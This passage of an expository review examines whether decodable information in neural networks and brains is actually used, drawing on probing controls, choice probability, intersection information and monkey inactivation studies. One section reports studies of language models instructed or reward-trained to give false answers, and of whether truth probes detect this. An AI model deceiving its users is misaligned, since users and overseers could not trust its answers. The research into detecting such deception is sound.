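| Nonlinear | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 13.1% | 7.7% |

All three control scores fell sharply when Li and colleagues randomised GPT-2's weights, so the scores depend on the network as well as the probe. Training evidently makes words easier to tell apart, which helps a probe memorise arbitrary tags for them.

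The two baselines also rank the probes differently. Prompting is the worst of the three by selectivity but the best by the random-network baseline, because its accuracy on a random network barely beats the 12.6% that comes from always choosing the most common tag. Li and colleagues concluded that prompting learns little by itself. But prompting works through the network's own layers, so randomising them also damages the probe, and the low score may show only that prompting needs a working network.

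Selectivity remains useful for comparing probes that read the same activations. Comparisons between layers are less reliable, because a difference in selectivity may reflect how easily a probe can identify words from each layer. Hewitt and Liang interpreted their ELMo result this way, and stressed that a score always depends on both the probe and the activations.

### Training a network that has no need for tense

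A probe may read information that is present in the activations but that the network does not need. Ravichander and colleagues tested this with control datasets in networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Unlike a control task, which changes the probe's labels, a control dataset changes the examples used to train the network.

The researchers took a standard collection of 392,702 sentence pairs and kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. They trained networks on these pairs and, for comparison, trained the same kinds of network on an equal number of pairs with mixed tenses. They then probed the sentence vectors from both groups of networks for tense, and repeated the experiment with the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object. The words that revealed the answer in the probe's training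 sentences did not occur in its test sentences, so the probe could not succeed by memorising them.

| Property | Probe accuracy, property constant in training | Probe accuracy, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.8% | 82.9% |
| Number of the subject | 78.8% | 79.5% |
| Number of the object | 75.5% | 76.1% |

These scores are for a recurrent network that averages its activations over the sentence. Chance was 50%. Three other kinds of network gave similar results, and the largest gap for tense was two points.

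Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with, which already distinguish "walks" from "walked". When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead and trained on the full collection, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% in the same kind of network. Probing a network that started with pretrained word vectors therefore measures the effects of both the vectors' training and the network's own.

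Even with random starting vectors, probes could still detect tense, scoring 63.1% on networks trained only on the past tense and 63.8% on those trained on mixed tenses. To find out how a network might pick up a useless property, the researchers built an artificial task with strings of the letters a and b, in which one string "followed" from another if both began with the same letter. They inserted a c at a random place in a randomly chosen half of the strings, so its presence was unrelated to the correct answer. A probe could still detect the c from the network's activations well above chance.

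Smaller networks retained less of this noise. Across networks of 10 to 600 units, accuracy on the main task stayed about the same, but the probe was worse at detecting the c in the smaller ones. Making the probe larger did not reliably help. A network with spare capacity can apparently keep irrelevant details because nothing in its training removes them.

The experiments show that a network can encode a property that did not help it in training, but not that the property has no effect on the network's output. A network trained only on past-tense sentences might still change its answer when a sentence is in the present tense, because nothing in its training made it ignore the difference. That network would be using tense under the causal definition of use, even though its training task did not require it.

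### Networks with known functions

The strength of a signal in a network also depends on things other than its importance. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image networks on pictures in which shape, texture and colour varied independently. Linear decoders could recover all three features from the untrained networks with accuracy well above chance. Training a network to classify one of these features made it easier to decode, unless its score was already at the maximum. The same training made the other two harder to decode, but they stayed above chance.

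When two features predicted the correct answer equally well, networks mostly learned the one that was easier to decode before training. They favoured colour over shape, and shape over texture. In one type of network, training made shape harder to decode from some layers, even though shape predicted the answer perfectly.

Hermann and Lampinen compared decodability with use in small networks that were given strings of ones and zeros with two features. A weighted sum could compute the easy feature, but the hard one required a nonlinear calculation. To measure how much a network relied on each feature, they tested it on strings in which the other feature was uninformative. The easy feature could be decoded quite accurately even when it didn't help predict the answer, while the hard feature could be decoded reliably only from networks that used it. In these networks, successful decoding was therefore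 good evidence that a network used the hard feature, but poor evidence that it used the easy one.

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, studied networks that needed both features. They trained a network on strings of 32 ones and zeros to produce two separate answers:

easy = A
hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

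*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to output two features of an input string. The easy feature is the value of one input, and the hard feature is 1 if an odd number of four other inputs are 1. The network learned to output both perfectly on new strings. Both features were linearly decodable from the last layer before the output, and both mattered equally to the output. But the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer's activity, and the hard one only about 5%.

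Part of the gap arose because networks learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one much later. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Most of the rest arose because a nonlinear feature can be computed in many ways, which spread its signal over many patterns of activity. Counting all of those patterns and also training the hard feature first eliminated the gap. Features present in only 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. The bias was common, but some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour even though they learned colour first.

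Weak signals are easily lost in noisy recordings. Suppose each feature shifts the activity along a single direction, and the easy feature accounts for ten times as much variance, so its shift is about 3.2 times as large. If noise limited the best decoder of the easy feature to 98% accuracy, the best decoder of the hard feature would be only 74% accurate. A researcher might conclude that the system relies more on the easy feature, even though both determine its output completely. Lampinen and colleagues raise the same concern about recordings from brains, although nobody yet knows whether brains have these biases.

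They also describe the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, a method of calculating with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A system built this way would use its inputs throughout the calculation, but a decoder without the key would be very unlikely to recover them.

Probes can also inherit the bias. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on their networks' activations to predict a label that matched the easy and the hard feature equally often. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. A researcher looking for a complex property may therefore end up with a probe for a simpler property that correlates with it. For this reason, word-count baselines are a useful check on probes for harmful requests.

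### Use in a particular network

A control can rule out a bad explanation for a probe's score, but the probe's success still does not show that the system uses the decoded information. Selectivity and description length would be identical for cases B and C of the toy system, although only the system in case C uses z.

Control datasets and networks with known functions provide evidence about networks that may differ from the one a researcher wants to understand. In Ravichander and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary network may have used tense, because tense varied in its training data. The matching scores of 82.8% and 82.9% mean only that a probe's success is not evidence that the network used tense, not that the network ignored it.

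How easily a probe can extract a feature may indicate whether the network uses it, but the findings are mixed. Belinkov cites a 2021 study by Charles Lovering and colleagues in which networks were more likely to make predictions consistent with a feature if its description length was short. In a 2020 study, Alex Tamkin and colleagues randomised particular layers of a language model before training it further on a task. The layers that mattered most were not always the ones where probes for that task had scored highest.

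Lampinen and colleagues could establish that their own networks used a feature because they changed the networks' activity. They calculated the average difference between the activity when a feature was present and when it was absent, then added or subtracted a multiple of that difference. This reversed the network's answer for that feature on every test string and left its answer for the other feature unchanged, except when they made a very large change to the hard feature. Reversing the answer took a smaller change for the hard feature than for the other, even though the hard feature accounted for far less of the layer's activity. Amnesic probing instead removes a property from the activations to see whether the network's performance suffers.

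## Comparing decoded information with behaviour

Researchers can look for evidence that a system uses decoded information by checking whether that information varies with the system's behaviour, which doesn't require changing the system's activity. Neuroscientists have made this kind of comparison with single neurons since the 1990s.

### Choice probability

Britten and colleagues recorded from area MT, the monkey's counterpart of V5/MT+, while monkeys judged the main direction of a cloud of moving dots. The firing of a single MT neuron predicted which direction the monkey would choose, even when the monkey saw exactly the same dots many times, so differences between stimuli could not explain the link. Wimmer, Compte and colleagues (2015) later reanalysed these recordings in *Sensory integration dynamics in a hierarchical network explains choice probabilities*, and Urai and Murphy (2016)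 describe the original finding in a commentary of the same title.

The usual measure of this link is choice probability, the probability that an ideal observer who knows only a neuron's spike count can predict the animal's choice. To calculate it, researchers group trials with the same stimulus by the animal's choice. They then compare random pairs of trials, one from each group, and calculate how often the neuron fired more on the trial with its preferred choice, counting a tie as half.

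Suppose a neuron prefers rightward motion, and the monkey sees the same dots six times. The neuron fires 9, 12 and 14 times when the monkey chooses right, and 8, 10 and 12 times when it chooses left. Pairing each count for a rightward choice with each count for a leftward choice gives nine pairs. The count for the rightward choice is higher in six, equal in one and lower in two. The tie counts as half, so the choice probability is (6 + 0.5)/9 = 0.72. A neuron unrelated to the choice would have a choice probability of 0.5. Real values are usually much closer to 0.5, and Wimmer and colleagues report averages between 0.51 and 0.54 for MT.

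A sensory neuron could predict an animal's choice without influencing it, by sharing noise with neurons that do influence it. On one interpretation, choice probabilities arise because random variation in sensory neurons influences the decision. If an animal chose by adding up the responses of 10,000 neurons with independent noise, each neuron would have a choice probability of only about 0.505, so larger values require noise that many neurons share.

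Feedback can also produce a choice probability above 0.5. Suppose the animal decides halfway through a trial, and a later brain area then sends back a signal that adds two spikes to the count of every neuron preferring the chosen direction. If a neuron's count over the whole trial otherwise has a standard deviation of four spikes, its choice probability will be about 0.64, even if it had no part in the decision. *A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas* adds a third possibility, in which only one neuron receives the feedforward or feedback signal directly, and its neighbours receive it through their connections with that neuron.

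Wimmer and colleagues simulated a sensory area connected to an area that accumulates evidence until one choice wins. Without feedback to the sensory area, choice probability rose quickly and then fell, because late fluctuations in sensory activity had little effect on a nearly settled decision. With feedback but no shared bottom-up noise, choice probability rose gradually as the decision formed. Together, the two effects produced the steady choice probability seen in monkeys.

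They then compared MT recordings from trials that repeated exactly the same dots with recordings from trials that used new random dots each time. None of the stimuli had an overall direction of motion.

| Part of the trial | Choice probability, same dots | Choice probability, new dots |
|---|---|---|
| First second | 0.512 | 0.532 |
| Second second | 0.533 | 0.529 |

New dots contain brief chance movements to the left or right, which affected both the neurons and the choice early in the trial. Later in the trial, it made no difference whether the dots were new, as expected if feedback produced most of the late signal. The early difference is better evidence that the recorded neurons influenced the choice, but the chance movements could also have affected the decision through other neurons.

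The neurons that best distinguish the stimuli also tend to have the highest choice probabilities, and researchers have often taken this as a sign of how the brain reads out these neurons. *Task-induced neural covariability as a signature of approximate Bayesian learning and inference* shows that feedback carrying the animal's current belief about the stimulus would produce the same relationship. The timing of choice signals is more useful for telling readout from feedback. *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* reports that in one monkey, choice signals in V2 appeared early and stayed roughly constant, while their timing in V1 strongly suggested feedback.

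Researchers disagree about how much of choice probability comes from feedback. *Can Serial Dependencies in Choices and Neural Activity Explain Choice Probabilities?* cites work that attributes nearly all of it to feedback in a similar task, but its own results complicate that view. An animal's earlier choices influence its next one, so feedback from the decision should carry traces of them, yet the researchers found no appreciable contribution from earlier choices. Either the feedback was weak or earlier choices entered the decision at a separate stage. Some experiments have measured choice signals before and after inactivating a brain area.

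### Correct and incorrect trials

Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007), in *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out*, applied similar logic to brain scans of people who had to tell three categories of shape apart. They reasoned that if people use the category information in a region, that information should be stronger when they answer correctly. Within the visual cortex, they could decode the category from both the retinotopic cortex, whose areas contain maps of the visual field, and the lateral occipital cortex (LOC), which responds strongly to the shapes of objects.

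Decoding differed between correct and incorrect trials only in the lateral occipital complex (LOC). Ritchie and colleagues report that the category could be decoded there when people answered correctly but not when they made a mistake. Williams and colleagues concluded that people use some, but not all, of the patterns that a decoder can read.

The LOC result makes it more likely that the brain uses the category information decoded there, but other explanations are possible. Lapses of attention on some trials might weaken the LOC pattern and separately impair performance. The brain could also recognise the shape elsewhere and then send the category back to the LOC.

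The result for retinotopic cortex is even weaker evidence that people do not use the information there. Visual information about the shapes comes through the retina, and a decoder might perform equally well on retinal activity from correct and incorrect trials if the mistakes arise later. de-Wit and colleagues suggest that later areas might transform the early patterns into representations of shape. They also note that V1 sends little or no output directly to the areas that make a final decision, so the brain could use V1 activity even if that activity does not track behaviour.

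Other studies compare performance over a range of difficulties. Marios Philiastides and Paul Sajda trained a classifier on electrical activity recorded from the scalp and found no significant difference between its accuracy curve and the participants'. Matching curves show that the signal contains enough information to account for performance. A stricter test would be whether the classifier and the person make mistakes on the same trials.

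### Distance from the decoder's boundary

A linear decoder gives more than a label, because activity can lie close to its boundary or far from it. If w is the vector of weights, x the activity and c the threshold, the distance is

d = |w·x − c| / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The decoder in the first section had weights of 2 and −1 and a threshold of 5. The point (6, 4) gives a sum of 8 and lies 3/√5 = 1.3 from the boundary. The point (9, 2) gives 16 and lies 11/√5 = 4.9 from it. Both get the label "cat", but the second is a clearer case.

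Signal detection theory, a standard account of perceptual decisions, likewise describes an observer as comparing evidence with a criterion. People usually respond faster when the evidence is far from the criterion. Thomas Carlson, J. Brendan Ritchie and colleagues therefore predicted that people would categorise objects faster when brain activity was further from a decoder's boundary. They found this relationship in one study with fMRI and another with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that neurons produce.

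Ritchie and colleagues treat such results as important to their argument about representation. They reject the decoder's dictum, and they also hold that predicting behaviour isn't enough to show that a region represents the decoded information. For example, V1 activity predicted whether people were perceiving a visual illusion, but Ritchie and colleagues attribute this to V1's effect on later processing. Information in a region may also correlate with behaviour even though it is in the wrong format for the rest of the brain to use.

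They propose using a psychological model to connect the arrangement of activity to behaviour. An observer's responses, unlike a classifier's labels, depend on how the brain reads its own signals. They argue that if distances between patterns of activity predict response times as the model requires, it is implausible that the information is present but badly formatted. Similarity judgments can also link activity to behaviour. Long Sha and colleagues asked people to rate how similar pictures of living and non-living things were, then looked for brain regions whose activity had the same similarity structure. A gradual scale of animacy, with no sharp division between living and non-living things, best explained the matching structure.

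We can test the proposal by imagining a brain region that only receives a copy of the decision signal. Suppose a decision depends on a value x in region P, where x is normally distributed around zero, and response time falls steadily as x moves away from zero. Region Q receives x plus independent noise of equal variance, and Q's activity has no effect on the decision. Distance from the boundary in Q would still correlate with response time at −0.46. A researcher who recorded only Q would see the relationship the psychological model predicts.

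The distance method is therefore a reasonable answer to the worry about format, but not to the worry about copies. Q's information is in a usable format, but nothing uses it. If the researcher also recorded P, they could compare trials with equal distances in P. Among those trials, distance in Q would no longer predict response time. But the researcher would need to know where to find P and measure it accurately. Ritchie and colleagues claim only that the results so far point to a better kind of evidence, not that they settle what any region represents.

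### Information about both stimulus and choice

A neuron can carry information about both the stimulus and the choice even when its stimulus information doesn't influence the choice. Suppose a neuron's spike count shows whether a light is on the left or right, while the timing of its first spike shows which lever the animal will press. If the animal ignores the light and presses levers at random, the neuron carries one bit of information about each, but none of its information about the light affects the choice.

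Intersection information measures the overlap. *MINT* (Lorenz, Engel and colleagues, 2025), a software toolbox for analysing neural information, defines it as the amount of stimulus information in neural activity that informs behaviour. It cannot exceed either the information the activity carries about the stimulus or the information the stimulus carries about the choice, so it is zero in the example. Calculating the overlap requires a definition of redundant information, and researchers have proposed several.

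In *Stimulus information guides the emergence of behavior-related signals in primary somatosensory cortex* (2024), Panniello, Gillon and colleagues used the measure to study learning. They imaged neurons in the cortical area that receives touch signals while eight mice learned to lick when a pole touched their whiskers in one position but not in another. Information about the pole was present from the start. Information about the mouse's choice was close to zero at first, but by the last stage of training more than half of the neurons carried it.

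As mice improve, their choices match the pole's position more often, so a neuron that signals only the position will also appear to signal the choice. Panniello and colleagues therefore selected trials so that performance was 75% at every stage, but choice information still increased. They also found that a growing share of the information about the pole's position contributed to the choice, so the animals appeared to read it out more efficiently.

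Park, Arazi and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, used intersection information to study the tendency to favour evidence that agrees with an earlier judgment. They used MEG to record from 30 people who saw 12 discs in quick succession on each trial. The discs' positions varied around a hidden average, which people estimated at the end by moving a joystick. After the sixth disc, people either judged whether the average lay to the left or right of a line, or received a cue that was correct 75% of the time.

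The seventh and eighth discs had more influence on the final estimate when they agreed with the earlier choice or cue. The brain might have recorded the disagreeing discs less precisely, or it might have recorded them just as precisely but given them less weight. These explanations make different predictions about the parietal cortex, a region towards the back of the brain that is involved in judging where things are.

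| Measure in the parietal cortex | Prediction if recording is worse | Prediction if readout is weaker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the disc's position | Lower for disagreeing discs | Same for both | No significant difference |
| Intersection information | Lower for disagreeing discs | Lower for disagreeing discs | Lower for disagreeing discs |

The data favoured equal information about position by nearly five to one after a cue, and by nearly three to one after a choice. People with a larger difference in intersection information had more biased estimates. Park and colleagues got similar results by training linear decoders to predict a disc's position, then correlating the decoders' predictions on new data with people's estimates. They suggest that people read the same kind of activity with less suitable weights when a disc disagreed with their judgment, much as cases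 B and C of the toy system apply different weights to identical activity.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that intersection information is a correlational measure, and case B shows how it can mislead. The layer stores z perfectly, and z agrees with the output on 90% of trials because it agrees with s. The intersection information about z is therefore 0.53 bits, although the system gives z a weight of zero. If the researcher varied z independently of s, the intersection information would fall to zero in case B and rise to one bit in case C.

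Park and colleagues took a similar precaution by analysing only trials on which the hidden average was close to the line, since otherwise the average would have linked every disc to the final estimate. This does not rule out the possibility that people took the positions from another area and the parietal cortex merely carried a copy of the same signal. In that case, a change in how they read the other area could produce the same result.

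### When a language model's answer differs from the truth

A probe that predicts whether a statement is true might be decoding either the statement's truth or the answer the language model is about to give. These are hard to tell apart while the model answers correctly, but researchers can make them differ by instructing the model to answer falsely.

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, gave language models factual statements, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", to label as true or false. They told the models to answer correctly in one prompt and incorrectly in another, and gave neither instruction in a third, neutral prompt. Not every model followed the instruction to answer incorrectly. These are the shares of simple statements that four of the models labelled correctly.

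| Model | Asked for correct answers | Asked for incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.1% | 10.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97.9% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.5% | 60.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.1% | 92.2% |

Long and colleagues probed the first two models' activations just before each answer. For each layer and prompt, they trained linear probes to predict the answer that the prompt called for. In Llama-3.1-8B, probe accuracy was close to chance in the first eight of 32 layers. In later layers, the more accurate of two kinds of probe peaked at 83.6% with the truthful prompt and 80.4% with the deceptive one.

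These scores cannot show whether the probes decode the statement's truth or the answer. Under the deceptive prompt, the required answer is "False" whenever the statement is true, so reversing the weights of a perfect truth probe would turn it into a perfect answer probe. Long and colleagues trained a new probe for each prompt, so each probe's weights could take whichever sign fit that prompt.

Long and colleagues suggest that the model preserves the facts and switches its answer in later layers. Their evidence is that a single boundary predicts the required answer under the truthful, neutral and deceptive prompts. But the same statement has opposite labels under the truthful and deceptive prompts, so a boundary that predicted both would be following the answer rather than the facts. They also used sparse autoencoders and found that activity in the middle layers differed much more between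 the truthful and deceptive prompts than between the truthful and neutral ones, but this difference could reflect the instruction itself. They did not intervene on the activations, and they acknowledge that their probes cannot establish the cause of the false answers.

A better test is to train a probe where the truth and the model's answer agree, then apply it unchanged where they differ. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, did this with a game in which a prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the true bit to an ally and the opposite to a rival. The probe's score, calculated in the same way as choice probability, is the chance that the probe gives a higher output on a random trial with a 1 than on a random trial with a 0.

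Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it gave rivals the wrong bit on every test trial. A probe trained on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals. It ranked the trials almost perfectly in reverse, so it tracked the model's answer instead of the true bit. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation, with the true bit as its label, could still decode that bit from the same activations, scoring 1.000. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have decoded a copy of the bit retained from the prompt.

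The direction a probe learns also depends on its training data. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained with one version of the prompt scored 0.080 on rival trials using that prompt, while a probe trained with a different prompt scored 0.986 on the same trials. Both had been perfectly accurate with allies. Without conversations in which truth and answer differed, a researcher would have had no reason to prefer either probe.

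Truth can also be confused with what a user expects to hear. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) prompted models to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that a true statement would go against the user's expectations. Probes trained on any one of five other types of truth worked on the remaining four but did poorly on this test. A probe trained on examples of all six types did well on each of them.

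These tests can identify which variable a probe follows, but a model may use a variable that disagrees with its answer. Gemma-2-9B gave a rival the wrong bit every time, so it must have used the correct bit at some stage, because nothing else in the prompt determined which answer would be wrong. A probe that reads the correct bit while the model outputs the wrong one may therefore be reading information the model used to produce its answer.

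## Inactivating and stimulating parts of the brain

Comparing neural activity with behaviour doesn't establish whether the activity influences a choice or merely accompanies it. Neuroscientists can test this directly by changing the activity and watching what the animal does. They have studied one case for more than three decades, in which monkeys judge which way a cloud of dots is moving.

### The dots task and area MT

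*Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes the task. The monkey keeps its gaze on a central point while dots appear to one side for one or two seconds. Each dot lasts briefly before another replaces it. Some replacements appear a fixed step away in one direction, and the rest appear at random. The percentage that step in the same direction is called the correlation, and a low correlation makes the task hard. When the dots vanish, two lights come on, and the monkey looks at the one that stands for the direction it thinks the dots moved. It gets a drink if it is correct.

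Area MT suits this task because more than 90% of its neurons prefer a particular direction of motion, and neurons with the same preference sit together in columns. Newsome and colleagues tested how well the firing of a single MT neuron could indicate the direction of motion. They paired each neuron with a hypothetical one that preferred the opposite direction, and chose the preferred direction of whichever fired more. For one neuron, the threshold (the correlation at which these choices were 82% correct) was 4.4%, compared with 6.1% for the monkey on the same trials. Of 60 neurons, 76% had thresholds within a factor of two of the monkey's.

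Destroying a small patch of MT with a neurotoxin raised a monkey's threshold three- to eightfold the next day, but only for dots in the half of the visual field that the patch served. The monkey could still judge the orientation of a stationary grating there as well as before. With daily practice, it recovered within a week. Another monkey lost all of MT in one hemisphere and never fully recovered.

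Newsome and colleagues recognised that these lesions did not show what MT contributes. MT might only supply a constant drive to another area that carries the direction signals. For example, a neuron in that area might fire when its total input exceeds 2. It receives a constant 2 from MT, and its other inputs add +1 for rightward motion and −1 for leftward motion. The totals are 3 and 1, so it fires only for rightward motion. Without MT, the totals are 1 and −1, and it never fires. The lesion would ruin the monkey's performance even though the input from MT carried no information about direction.

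### Stimulating MT

In 1990, Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome published an experiment that could distinguish a constant drive from a direction signal. On a random half of the trials, they passed a 10-microamp current through an electrode in MT for as long as the dots were visible. A current of this size directly activates neurons within about 85 micrometres of the electrode, roughly the scale of one column. If the brain reads direction from MT, extra firing in a column that prefers rightward motion should have the same effect as adding dots that move to the right.

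They stimulated 62 sites in three monkeys. Choices changed significantly at 30 sites, and at 29 of those they shifted toward the direction that the stimulated neurons preferred. The researchers expressed each shift as the extra correlation, s, that would have had the same effect. It was 7.7% at one site and 20.1% at another. The shift enters the equation for the monkey's choices like this:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x + s)))

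Here P is the probability of choosing the neurons' preferred direction, x is the correlation of the dots (negative for the opposite direction), and β is the monkey's sensitivity. Suppose β is 0.1 and the dots move against the preferred direction with a correlation of 10%. Without stimulation, the monkey would choose the preferred direction on 27% of trials. A shift of 7.7% would raise this to 44%, and a shift of 20.1% would raise it to 73%, so the monkey would usually report the wrong direction.

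The current could not have produced these results by driving the monkey's eyes in a single direction, because the lights' positions varied from site to site with the neurons' preferences. The current also did not seem to spread far. In one case, neurons at two sites only 250 micrometres apart preferred opposite directions, and stimulating them pushed the monkey's choices in opposite directions. The effect weakened greatly or disappeared when the dots appeared in a part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons did not cover.

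A constant drive has no preferred direction, so it cannot explain these shifts. The experiment is strong evidence that the brain uses direction signals from MT in this task. It is weaker evidence about how the brain reads those signals, because electrical current makes neighbouring neurons fire together in a way that moving dots do not. Newsome and colleagues also cautioned that they had tailored the dots to MT neurons, and that other judgments of motion might rely on other areas.

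### A stronger choice signal in LIP

The monkey still has to turn a direction signal into an eye movement. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of the parietal cortex, fire when a monkey is planning to look at a particular place. *Motion perception* (Shadlen and Newsome, 1996) described an initial study of these neurons during the dots task. If the monkey is going to choose the target in an LIP neuron's part of space, the neuron fires more and more while the dots are visible, and its firing rises faster when the motion is stronger.

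This is how a running total of evidence would behave. In the standard model, the brain adds noisy samples of evidence until the total reaches a limit, then commits to a choice. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, Stine, Trautmann and colleagues (2023) recorded many LIP neurons at once and found that their combined activity on single trials wandered up and down as such a total should. Many researchers concluded that LIP either computes the decision or closely reflects the computation.

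Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, tested whether monkeys need this decision-related activity. Two monkeys judged the overall direction of 19 small patches of drifting stripes over seven pulses of 150 milliseconds each. Choice probability, which measures how closely a neuron's firing is linked to the animal's choice, averaged 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP, so the monkey's choice would have been easier to decode from LIP.

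The researchers then silenced each area with muscimol, a drug that stops neurons firing but spares nerve fibres that only pass through. They injected 40 to 80 micrograms per session, 56.4 on average, at sites where they had found the most neurons with typical responses. They confirmed the silencing with electrodes at least a millimetre away and estimated that it reached about 2.5 millimetres in every direction. The median session had 409 trials.

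| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with muscimol | 6 | 21 |
| Change in sensitivity | −68.5% | −3.7% (not significant) |
| Change in bias toward one target | No systematic change | −0.4% (not significant) |

Silencing MT impaired the monkeys' performance far more than silencing LIP, even though MT had the weaker choice signal. Their performance recovered when the patches were moved to a part of the visual field that the silenced region of MT does not represent, so the drug had not just made them drowsy or inattentive. Silencing LIP may still have had a small effect. The reported statistics are compatible with a true loss of sensitivity of up to about 9%, but not with a loss close to the one from silencing MT.

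Katz and colleagues also showed that the drug had affected LIP. When the monkeys were free to look at either of two remembered targets, silencing LIP reduced choices of the target on the opposite side by about 9%. Christopoulos, Kagan and Andersen (2018), in *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions*, found larger effects in a similar task. Their monkeys chose the target on the opposite side 23–36% less often when they responded with their eyes, and 11–12% less often when they responded by reaching. Activity in LIP therefore affects some choices, but whether it affects judgments of motion is disputed.

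Katz and colleagues found no sign in the monkeys' accuracy that another area took over when LIP was inactivated, either within sessions or from one session to the next. In six more sessions, they put both targets on the side of the visual field that the inactivated LIP represents, so that the intact LIP in the other hemisphere could help less. Performance still did not clearly change.

### Two replies

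Katz and colleagues had placed one of the targets, rather than the moving patches, in the region of space that the silenced LIP neurons covered. They suggested that the reverse arrangement might reveal more. Yang Zhou and David Freedman compared the two arrangements in a 2019 paper. According to their abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness and planning actions*, silencing the parietal cortex affected both sensory and motor aspects of decisions. The impairment was greater when the stimulus, rather than a target, was in the affected region of space.

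Their result shows that the parietal cortex contributes to visual decisions, but it does not contradict the earlier finding. The choice signal that Katz and colleagues recorded came from neurons that respond to the part of space containing a target. LIP could help monkeys evaluate what they see even if the brain does not rely on that signal to choose between two eye movements.

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues challenged the finding more directly in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation* (2022). Two monkeys did the dots task, and two judged which of two flashed targets had appeared first. They silenced LIP with muscimol in three of the monkeys. In the fourth, they used a virus to give LIP neurons an engineered receptor that suppresses firing when the animal receives the drug clozapine.

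In the first hundred trials after the first inactivation, all four monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the inactivation less often than before. Across sessions with a clear initial bias, they were right on about 60% of trials when the correct target was on that side, and on 80–100% when it was on the other. The bias faded over a few hundred trials and was almost gone after 500. It was smaller in later sessions in the three monkeys that received muscimol. Recordings showed that the inactivated neurons stayed silent throughout, so some other part of the brain must have compensated.

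The compensation was specific to the task. At the end of the experiment, the researchers offered two of the monkeys a treat on each side, and both still strongly preferred the one on the unaffected side.

A bias that fades within a session cannot alone explain why Katz and colleagues found no effect. If a bias shrinks steadily to zero over 500 trials, its average over the first 409 is still 59% of its starting size. Jeurissen and colleagues gave more weight to how much of LIP each group had silenced. They mapped the relevant neurons over a strip of cortex 6 to 10 millimetres long and silenced about 1.5 times the volume that Katz and colleagues did. A silenced region 5 millimetres across would leave many of these neurons active, and they might compensate almost immediately.

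Katz and colleagues had some evidence against this explanation. Larger doses did not produce larger effects in their monkeys, although all their doses were high. Jeurissen and colleagues also suggested that the drifting patches were so conspicuous that the monkeys barely needed to add up evidence over time. But Katz and colleagues had also tried the classic dots in two experiments and found no impairment. No one has yet repeated the 2016 design with the larger injections, which would be the clearest way to settle the disagreement.

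### Why silencing an area may change nothing

An animal may normally use an area's activity and still perform well without it. Suppose areas P and Q both carry a variable z, and a later area averages whichever inputs are active. When z is 1, both areas signal 1 and the average is 1. Silencing Q leaves only P, so the average is still 1. But if a researcher makes Q signal −1, the average falls to 0, which shows that Q affects the output even though silencing it has no effect.

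Jeurissen and colleagues propose that something similar happens in the brain, where later areas detect that one source has failed and turn to others. They summarize the problem as "causation does not imply necessity". They also cite a study in which monkeys compensated even faster than in their own experiment, within a single trial, when researchers used light to suppress neurons in MT.

A lack of effect can also mean that the drug missed too many of the relevant neurons, or that the task did not depend on them. Before concluding that a brain does not use an area's activity, a researcher would need to rule out these possibilities, as well as an effect too small to detect. Katz and colleagues ruled out more of them than most researchers do, but their result could still be disputed.

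### Choice signals that survive silencing

*Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* (Hou, Laamerad and colleagues, 2026) used muscimol to find out where choice signals come from, rather than to test whether behaviour suffers. The study analysed local field potentials, the voltage fluctuations that an electrode picks up from the tissue around it. These partly reflect the input that neurons receive, so they persist after muscimol stops the neurons from firing. If a field potential still predicts the animal's choice while the local neurons are silent, their output cannot be the reason.

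The researchers recorded from MT while two monkeys judged moving dots, and from V4 while two others judged whether a noisy pattern was made of rings or spokes. Silencing either area made the monkeys worse at their task, so the researchers then used easier stimuli to keep performance the same as before. They calculated choice probability for the strength of the field potential in three frequency ranges.

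| Frequency of the field potential | MT, before and after muscimol | V4, before and after muscimol |
|---|---|---|
| 70–150 Hz (high gamma) | 0.509, then 0.499 | 0.532, then 0.503 |
| 30–70 Hz (low gamma) | 0.517, then 0.518 | 0.535, then 0.524 |
| 5–30 Hz (alpha and beta) | Differed between monkeys | Differed between monkeys |

Hou and colleagues conclude that the high-gamma signal, which disappeared, is consistent with a causal influence on the choice, and that the low-gamma signal, which remained, is not causal. The slowest signals partly reflected the previous trial. In three of the four monkeys, even pre-stimulus activity predicted the choice better after an unrewarded trial than after a rewarded one.

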